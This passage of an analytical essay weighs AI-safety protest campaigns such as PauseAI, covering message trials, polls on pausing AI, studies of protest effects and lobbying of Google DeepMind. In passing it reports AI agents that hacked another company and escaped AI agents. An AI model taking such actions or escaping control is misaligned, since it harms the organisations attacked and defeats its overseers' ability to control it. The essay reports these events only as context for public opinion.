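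Data centre campaigns are hard to compare with marches about extinction because they have both a more popular complaint and a decision they can win. Their size therefore doesn't show whether the complaint or the chance of winning draws people in. Seattle residents sent their council more than 96,000 emails before it adopted a moratorium, but an email takes much less effort than a march, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Social Change Lab's trial is better evidence about the effect of the message because it held the opportunity to act roughly constant, while the data centre campaigns better support the idea that people turn out when they think they can win.

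### Which harm should campaigners stress?

Trippenbach and colleagues favor campaigns that lead with concerns about jobs and children. They argue that campaigning on everyday concerns would make AI more prominent in the minds of the public and politicians, and so create demand for rules that also reduce the largest risks. Transformer pointed to the climate movement, which tied immediate harms such as traffic pollution to a long-term danger.

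That precedent works because the same cars cause both problems, so taking them off the road helps with both. But a law that keeps children away from chatbots would not slow the training of more powerful models, so PauseAI's side of the dispute objects that focusing on local harms draws people to demands that don't address the gravest risk. In Uruguay, for example, campaigners objected to a Google data centre that would have used 2 million gallons of drinking water a day. Google made the project smaller and agreed not to cool it with water, then went ahead.

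Data centres are still the best candidate for a shared cause, since companies need them to train frontier models. A national moratorium on building them could slow training, but a local one mostly moves construction elsewhere, perhaps to another country, which brings back the problem of foreign developers.

PauseAI UK already accepts some of the case for warning about local harms, because it regards concern about jobs as a step towards concern about extinction. Whether that works depends on how many recruits go on to support a pause. The table shows what share of the recruits from each of the other arguments would have to support a pause for that argument to produce as many supporters as the extinction argument. It rests on two generous assumptions, that index scores are proportional to the number of people each argument recruits and that everyone who joins because of extinction supports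 a pause.

| Argument | Index score | Share who must come to support a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 | 14% |
| Job loss | 58 | 24% |
| Damage to relationships | 38 | 37% |
| Extinction | 14 | 100%, by assumption |

Nobody has measured the real share. It could be lower than one in seven if people stop protesting once the council rejects a data centre, or higher if opposing the data centre leads them to read about AI and meet other campaigners.

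Some measures may win support without changing anyone's mind about AI risk. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that Americans supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. The six included government testing of AI systems, an emergency off switch and stricter export controls on chips, but not a pause.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that politicising AI reduces the potential for mobilisation, based on an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. This supports PauseAI's effort to stay non-partisan over Pull the Plug's alliance with other left-wing causes, though opposition to data centres has so far united American conservatives and progressives.

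A field experiment could settle much of the dispute. PauseAI could send leaflets about water, jobs or extinction to randomly chosen streets, all inviting people to the same march, and count how many people each message brought. If one leaflet in 2,000 brought a marcher, PauseAI would need about 47,000 leaflets per message to have a good chance of detecting a message that worked twice as well. It would then need to follow the recruits for a year and ask them to do something for a treaty, preferably after some of them had won their local fight. A message that filled the march but lost everyone afterwards would be a poor choice for PauseAI, though it might suit Pull the Plug very well.

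### Do the British findings apply elsewhere?

Extinction ranked last in both the British trial and the American test, although their methods differed, and the experiments on labour found similar effects in both countries. The high rank of environmental harm also fits the American campaigns against data centres, since the concerns opponents most often gave Gallup were water, energy, land, noise and pollution. But the American evidence includes no trial that compares the environment with extinction and measures willingness to act.

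The ranking may also have changed in Britain. Social Change Lab ran its trial before OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July 2026 and before Coxon's warning in September. Both events made loss of control seem less remote, and people in the trial were more willing to act on harms that seemed close in time.

The warnings that move people to act may differ more between richer and poorer countries than between Britain and the United States. At least 11 African governments have together spent more than $2 billion on surveillance systems that use AI, and Waging Nonviolence reports that AI infrastructure in Africa often raises as much concern about surveillance as about energy. In China, people who signed a real petition against frontier AI would be putting their names to criticism of a national project, so a researcher who counted signatures would be measuring courage as much as concern.

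## What the protests have changed in public debate

Protests against AI could affect press coverage, public opinion, and what politicians and companies do. All of these have changed since 2023, but the protests may not be the cause, because AI has also changed and many people who never joined a protest have warned about it.

### Press attention

Press coverage is the easiest effect to trace, because stories about a protest would not exist without it. PauseAI UK lists MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal among the outlets that covered the London march of February 2026. The group's August 2025 letter to Google DeepMind also drew national headlines, as Anton Leicht, an AI policy writer who opposes the campaign, noted in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*.

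It is harder to tell whether the protests increased total coverage of AI risk. An editor who sends a reporter to a march may be dropping another story about AI. By the autumn of 2026, newspapers could also write about escaped AI agents, a researcher's resignation and a bill to ban superintelligence, all of which they would have covered without any marches.

### Was the public already worried?

Most Americans already wanted AI to slow down before the protests could have persuaded them. In August 2023, three months after PauseAI's first protests, 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and only 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% thought the speed was "about right" and 8% thought it was "too slow", according to the Los Angeles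 Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The questions differ, so the eight-point gap between the two polls means little.

The answer options also affect poll results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% for February 2026, almost the same as AP-NORC's figure for October. But 16% of Pew's respondents were "not sure", while AP-NORC's published answers leave room for hardly any unsure respondents. Among people with an opinion, the figures are 75% in February and about 65% in October. The two polls can therefore be read as showing either no change or a ten-point fall in worry, and neither comparison is reliable.

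Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned in September 2026 that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The word "potentially" makes the statement easy to agree with, and almost half of the 73% were only "somewhat" concerned. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, which are closer to what PauseAI fears most.

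Support for a pause in AI development depends heavily on what other options a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, asked about one that would last until AI was proven safe. Politico's poll, which Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) describes, asked people to choose between pausing and continuing. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% of respondents chose slowing down.

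| Poll | Choice offered | Support for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |
| Politico, September 2026 | A pause to reduce risks, or continued development | 48% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stopping powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, slowing down, or two other options | 30% |

Many Americans would apparently accept a pause but prefer something milder, and they also worry about foreign developers. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people wanted development to slow down, yet most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Both can happen only if China slows down too. This gives campaigners for a treaty an opportunity, but a politician who proposed stopping only American companies would be defying much of the public.

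### Why a trend is not an effect

Our World in Data points out that long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI is rare. The most useful polls repeat the same question.

| Question to Americans | Pollster | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew | 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 52% in June 2026 |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 46% in April 2023, 36% in late 2024 |
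| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | Quinnipiac | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026, 53% in September 2026 |

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that concern rose most between 2022 and 2023. In that time OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, leading scientists warned of human extinction, and PauseAI's first protest in Brussels drew five people. London's protests have since grown from a handful of people to about a thousand, but Pew's figure is the same as it was in 2023. Concern jumped similarly in Britain, where more people came to see AI as a top threat to human survival. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) connects that rise with ChatGPT and the scientists' warning.

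Public concern about AI can also fall. The Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, has reportedly found less concern about loss of control than before, though this is unconfirmed. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. By the end of 2024 the figure had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs, a drop too large to be sampling error. It rose again during 2025.

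PauseAI spread from a single city to more than a dozen countries during the twenty months in which public concern fell. Nobody knows how concern would have changed without the protests, and it might have fallen even further. The timing therefore doesn't show that protesters caused either the fall or the later rise.

To measure how protests affect public concern, researchers need to compare cities that had a protest with similar cities that did not. If concern rises by six points in the first group and five in the second, the protests account for about one point of the rise, and whatever affected both groups explains the other five.

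In autumn 2026, Politico asked people in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States about pausing AI development. Between 45.1% and 50.8% in each country chose a pause, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). London has had far larger protests than Madrid or Berlin, but support for a pause in Britain can be at most 5.7 points higher than in any of the other countries. This rough comparison makes it unlikely that protests have a large effect on support for a pause, though it doesn't rule out a small one, since the countries differ in many other ways.

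### Accidents, jobs and warnings from insiders

Fear for jobs has grown alongside general pessimism about AI. In March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, 14 points more than a year before (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*). The share who thought AI would do them more harm than good rose by 11 points over the same period. CBS News noted that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other respects. But fear for jobs can't explain all of the pessimism, because YouGov's respondents became more worried about extinction during 2025 while fewer of them expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry.

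Job fears are also hard to separate from company heads' frequent warnings about jobs. In Britain, nearly six in ten people agree with a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). Some may have got the idea from Amodei, and others from watching their own employers.

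The accidents and warnings of summer 2026 had surprisingly little effect on some opinions. The South Korean reporter 최 wrote in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차* that security incidents, such as the hacking of the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, had increased public unease. But the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their own lives was 55% in March and 53% in September, a difference well within the margin of error. Opposition to a local data centre rose from 65% to 72%, which is probably a real change.

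David Shor's polling and the rush of PauseAI volunteers after Jacob Coxon's warning both suggest that people thought more about AI that autumn. The insiders seem to have made an existing worry more urgent, without persuading many new people that AI would harm them. Protesters may have helped by giving people whose worry had grown a group to join, rather than by causing the worry.

### What protest has done for other causes

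In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, Gethin and Pons (2024) studied 14 American movements between 2017 and 2022, on issues such as guns, immigration and the environment. They used Twitter posts, Google searches and frequent surveys to track opinion before and after each movement began, and compared areas with more and less protest. The movements prompted a lot of online activity but, with one exception, hardly changed opinions or voting. Gethin and Pons call these "precise null effects", meaning that the estimates are close to zero, with margins of error narrow enough to rule out large effects. The exception was the Black Lives Matter movement after the death of George Floyd, which changed views on racial discrimination and won votes for the Democrats.

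Other economists have found larger effects by comparing places where it rained on the day of a protest with places that stayed dry. Rain keeps some people away from a protest but should not otherwise affect how people there vote a year later, so if the dry places vote differently, the larger crowds are the likely reason. The conservative Tea Party movement held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. Where the weather was good, the rallies were bigger and the Republicans won more votes in the following year's elections. In the three strongest studies of this kind, each additional nonviolent protester did as much for the cause, on average, as persuading about 12 voters.

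That average may be too high. Neighbouring counties share their weather, so the studies contain fewer independent comparisons than they seem to, and positive results tend to be published more readily. The studies also all concern large, fairly mainstream American protests. Even if the figure held for PauseAI UK, the thousand people who marched in November would correspond to 12,000 voters, or about 18 in each parliamentary constituency. Britons who want a pause also have no obvious party to vote for, whereas Tea Party supporters could vote Republican.

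The two kinds of study can both be right. A well-attended rally might produce a local group that canvasses voters for the next year, which would affect an election without changing national opinion in the weeks after the rally. But the study of 14 movements is probably the better guide for a new movement such as PauseAI. It covers many movements that achieved little, so its average is closer to what a new campaigner should expect.

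Both kinds of study mostly concern lawful crowds. Clara Vandeweerdt reports a British trial on disruptive activism in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*. Her team collected mainstream news articles on disruptive environmental protests over two years and chose 100 at random, with more widely read articles more likely to be chosen. They gave 2,573 adults one article each and compared them with 649 who read none.

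Reading an article raised the share of people who named the environment as one of Britain's top problems from 13% to about 26%, if the reported figures are percentage points. Support for three environmental policies rose from 47% to 50%, while the share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell from 54% to 49%. Concern about climate change and willingness to act did not measurably change.

These results are preliminary, and the gain in policy support is small enough that a simple comparison of the two groups could have missed it. Nobody knows whether the effects of reading one article fade by the next day or build up over many articles. The researchers asked twelve colleagues which mattered more, the gain in policy support or the loss of identity. Six leaned towards policy support, one towards identity, and five couldn't say.

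If the British trial's findings also hold for AI, coverage of a blockade could make people think more about AI but less inclined to join its opponents. The first effect may matter more to politicians who already know that voters want regulation. The second is a bigger risk for PauseAI, which needs volunteers. But people have argued about the environment for decades, and many have only recently formed a view on AI, so they may be easier to sway on AI in either direction.

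### The radical flank effect

The radical flank effect is the help or harm that a movement's radical wing does to its moderate wing. Radicals can help by drawing attention to the cause or by making the moderates look reasonable. They can also disgrace everyone associated with them.

Transformer gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the roadblocks, and the group itself said it had failed. But Social Change Lab credits the group with making insulation a much more prominent issue, after which moderate campaigners won policy changes.

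Violence is more likely to do harm. A study of the riots that followed Martin Luther King's murder in 1968, which also used rainfall to estimate the effect of protest, found that they moved white voters towards the Republicans. The comparison with the attack on Altman's home is loose, because that was a firebomb thrown by one man, but the study gives the peaceful groups little reason to hope that such attacks will help them.

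According to Leicht, radicals help moderates only if people can clearly tell them apart. PauseAI has tried to distinguish itself by banning all lawbreaking. But its name resembles Stop AI's, reporters often write about the two together, and the man charged with attacking Altman's home had posted in both groups' forums. If someone blocks a road for Stop AI, many readers will probably blame "AI protesters" in general. Stop AI could still help PauseAI, since a politician who considers the ban Stop AI wants absurd may find PauseAI's treaty moderate by comparison. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI. Researchers could test this with Vandeweerdt's method, by showing some participants an article about a Stop AI blockade and then asking all participants what they think of PauseAI's demands.

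### The letter to Google DeepMind

The best evidence that a protest group has affected a developer comes from an open letter that PauseAI UK published in August 2025. In it, more than 60 British politicians criticised Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments. Time magazine, which broke the story, reported that the company had not let the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, examine Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro.

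The order of events shows only that the letter could have made the difference. Time's article might have embarrassed Google even without the politicians' involvement. The institute might have pressed for access in private, or Google might have wanted more outside testing because the new model was more capable. PauseAI UK calls the change notable but doesn't claim to have caused it. An account from someone who took part in Google's decision would be much stronger evidence.

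The letter could plausibly have influenced Google, though, because it asked for something easy that Google had already promised. The people who signed it could also help to regulate the company, which has a large British workforce and a reputation to protect in London. None of these reasons would apply to a demand that Google stop training models. Early testing also did not stop Google from releasing Gemini 3 Pro.

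PauseAI UK had a more certain influence on the December 2025 debate about AI safety in Westminster Hall, Parliament's second debating chamber, where debates don't change the law. By its own account, the group proposed the debate, sent a memo to every MP beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. Several MPs who had signed the letter took part.

The letter and the debate were both lobbying. When PauseAI UK began the campaign, it had never drawn more than 50 people to a protest, so its members' willingness to write to their MPs probably helped more than the size of its crowds.

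### Politicians and companies elsewhere

In the United States, public opposition helped defeat a proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025, when 99 senators voted to remove it from a bill. Leicht credits popular anger, which the activist Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn used to pressure their fellow Republicans. PauseAI also campaigned against the proposal, but Leicht considers its contribution tiny compared with Bannon's.

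In September 2026, Senator Sanders proposed a pause, and Representative Greg Casar joined him. Common Dreams linked the proposal to the whistleblowers who were speaking out at the time, and reported that more than two-thirds of voters in one poll agreed with it. Protesters had been asking for a pause for three years and may have made the idea familiar, but the timing suggests that the whistleblowers were the immediate cause.

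The same goes for the companies. Amodei wrote an essay favouring a slowdown that September, after warnings from current and former Anthropic employees, and Blaze Media reported that the warnings had prompted it. Hassabis had backed a conditional pause in January, but he was answering a journalist rather than the hunger strikers.

Outside Britain and the United States, there is even less evidence that the protests have changed public debate. In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that she favoured a more cautious approach to the most powerful models. She announced talks with leading developers and international work on testing and early warning. PauseAI had held its conference in the same parliament seven months earlier, and several people who attended have since met their own representatives. But no evidence links her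 speech to those meetings, and she spoke amid the same flood of warnings that moved Sanders.

People with narrower complaints about AI have won clearer victories. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 cases in which people made specific demands of those responsible for an AI system. British students forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had set their exam grades, and Google's employees got the company to give up military work. The study covers well-documented, high-profile cases, so its sample is no guide to how often such campaigns succeed. In these cases, success was often partial or reversible, and it was more likely when people could point to a tangible harm and to whoever had caused it, as the students could with their grades. Campaigners against superintelligence cannot point to such a harm, because the one they object to has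 not happened yet.

One of the 43 cases involves a foreign developer. European regulators fined Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition, for breaking EU privacy law. Clearview did not comply, and the regulators had little means of forcing it to, because it had no offices or assets in the EU. A campaign can therefore persuade its own authorities to act and still fail to change what a foreign developer does.

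### Should there be a movement at all?

Leicht argued in September 2025, before the largest marches, that people worried about AI safety should not try to build a popular movement. One of his reasons is that a movement needs a simple demand that stays the same for years, but the policies that would make AI safer keep changing as the technology does. His example is a threshold of 10^25 training operations, which he says would be unworkable by now. PauseAI's treaty proposal includes that threshold. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, so an AI safety movement has no agreed way to tell when to change its demands.

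He also expects other causes to take over the movement. Most people who dislike AI worry about jobs, the environment or the power of big companies, and these concerns are easier to campaign on than loss of control. PauseAI UK answers that its name commits it to a pause. The separate London marches of autumn 2026 offer some evidence for both views. PauseAI UK kept its message, but its alliance with Pull the Plug did not produce a lasting joint campaign.

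Organisers also fear that AI will become a partisan issue. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that AI must avoid the fate of climate change, which divides Americans by party. That division may already have begun. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had this worry in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% by September 2026. The parties were still close in June 2026 on the speed of AI, which 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought was too fast (YouGov, 2026). In October, AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought so. The two polls came from different pollsters, but between them President Trump had rejected a slowdown and Sanders had proposed a ban. Their dispute reached far more Americans than a few hundred marchers in San Francisco did, so it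 is the more likely cause of the wider gap.

Leicht's most original argument is that funded campaigns could discredit spontaneous protest. Politicians pay attention to 5,000 angry callers because they assume many more voters feel the same. If they learn that a funded campaign organised the calls, they may dismiss those callers, and then people who called of their own accord as well. Leicht thinks Bannon's push worked because nobody could say that AI safety groups had arranged it. The argument is weaker when independent polls show the same opinion, as they now do. A senator who suspects that PauseAI scripted a call can still read that 86% of Americans support independent safety standards, even if these slow AI down.

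Finally, Leicht worries that protesters could discredit the experts who advise governments quietly. Most people don't know the field well, so they may judge a careful researcher by the last protester they saw on television, especially if the same donors fund both. He prefers narrow groups such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children, because they can gain political support without the whole field being blamed for one group's mistakes.

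The organisers reply that expert lobbying alone has already failed. Experts helped shape President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, but Trump rescinded it. They won testing and transparency rules in the EU's AI Act, but by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay them. Meanwhile, a network of political funds backed by investors and OpenAI's president raised more than $100 million to support industry-friendly candidates. De Simone argued that campaigners should not trust AI companies, just as climate activists should not have trusted Exxon. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab said that experts underestimate the public's ability to understand complicated subjects.

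The reply shows that experts can lose their gains when no voters support them, but not that protesters would have saved those gains. The organised movement contributed little to the 2025 Senate vote, the strongest example of public pressure, and PauseAI UK's most traceable results came from memos and meetings with MPs, the kind of work Leicht recommends. The marches haven't visibly ruined the experts' standing either, since politicians and company heads were quoting the experts' warnings more than ever by autumn 2026.

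Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK regards the British campaign against slavery, which combined lobbying inside Parliament with growing support outside it, as a hopeful precedent. Its founders formed their committee in 1787, and Parliament banned the slave trade twenty years later, in 1807. Slavery itself lasted about three decades longer. Many of PauseAI's marchers don't believe they have even the twenty years it took to ban the trade.
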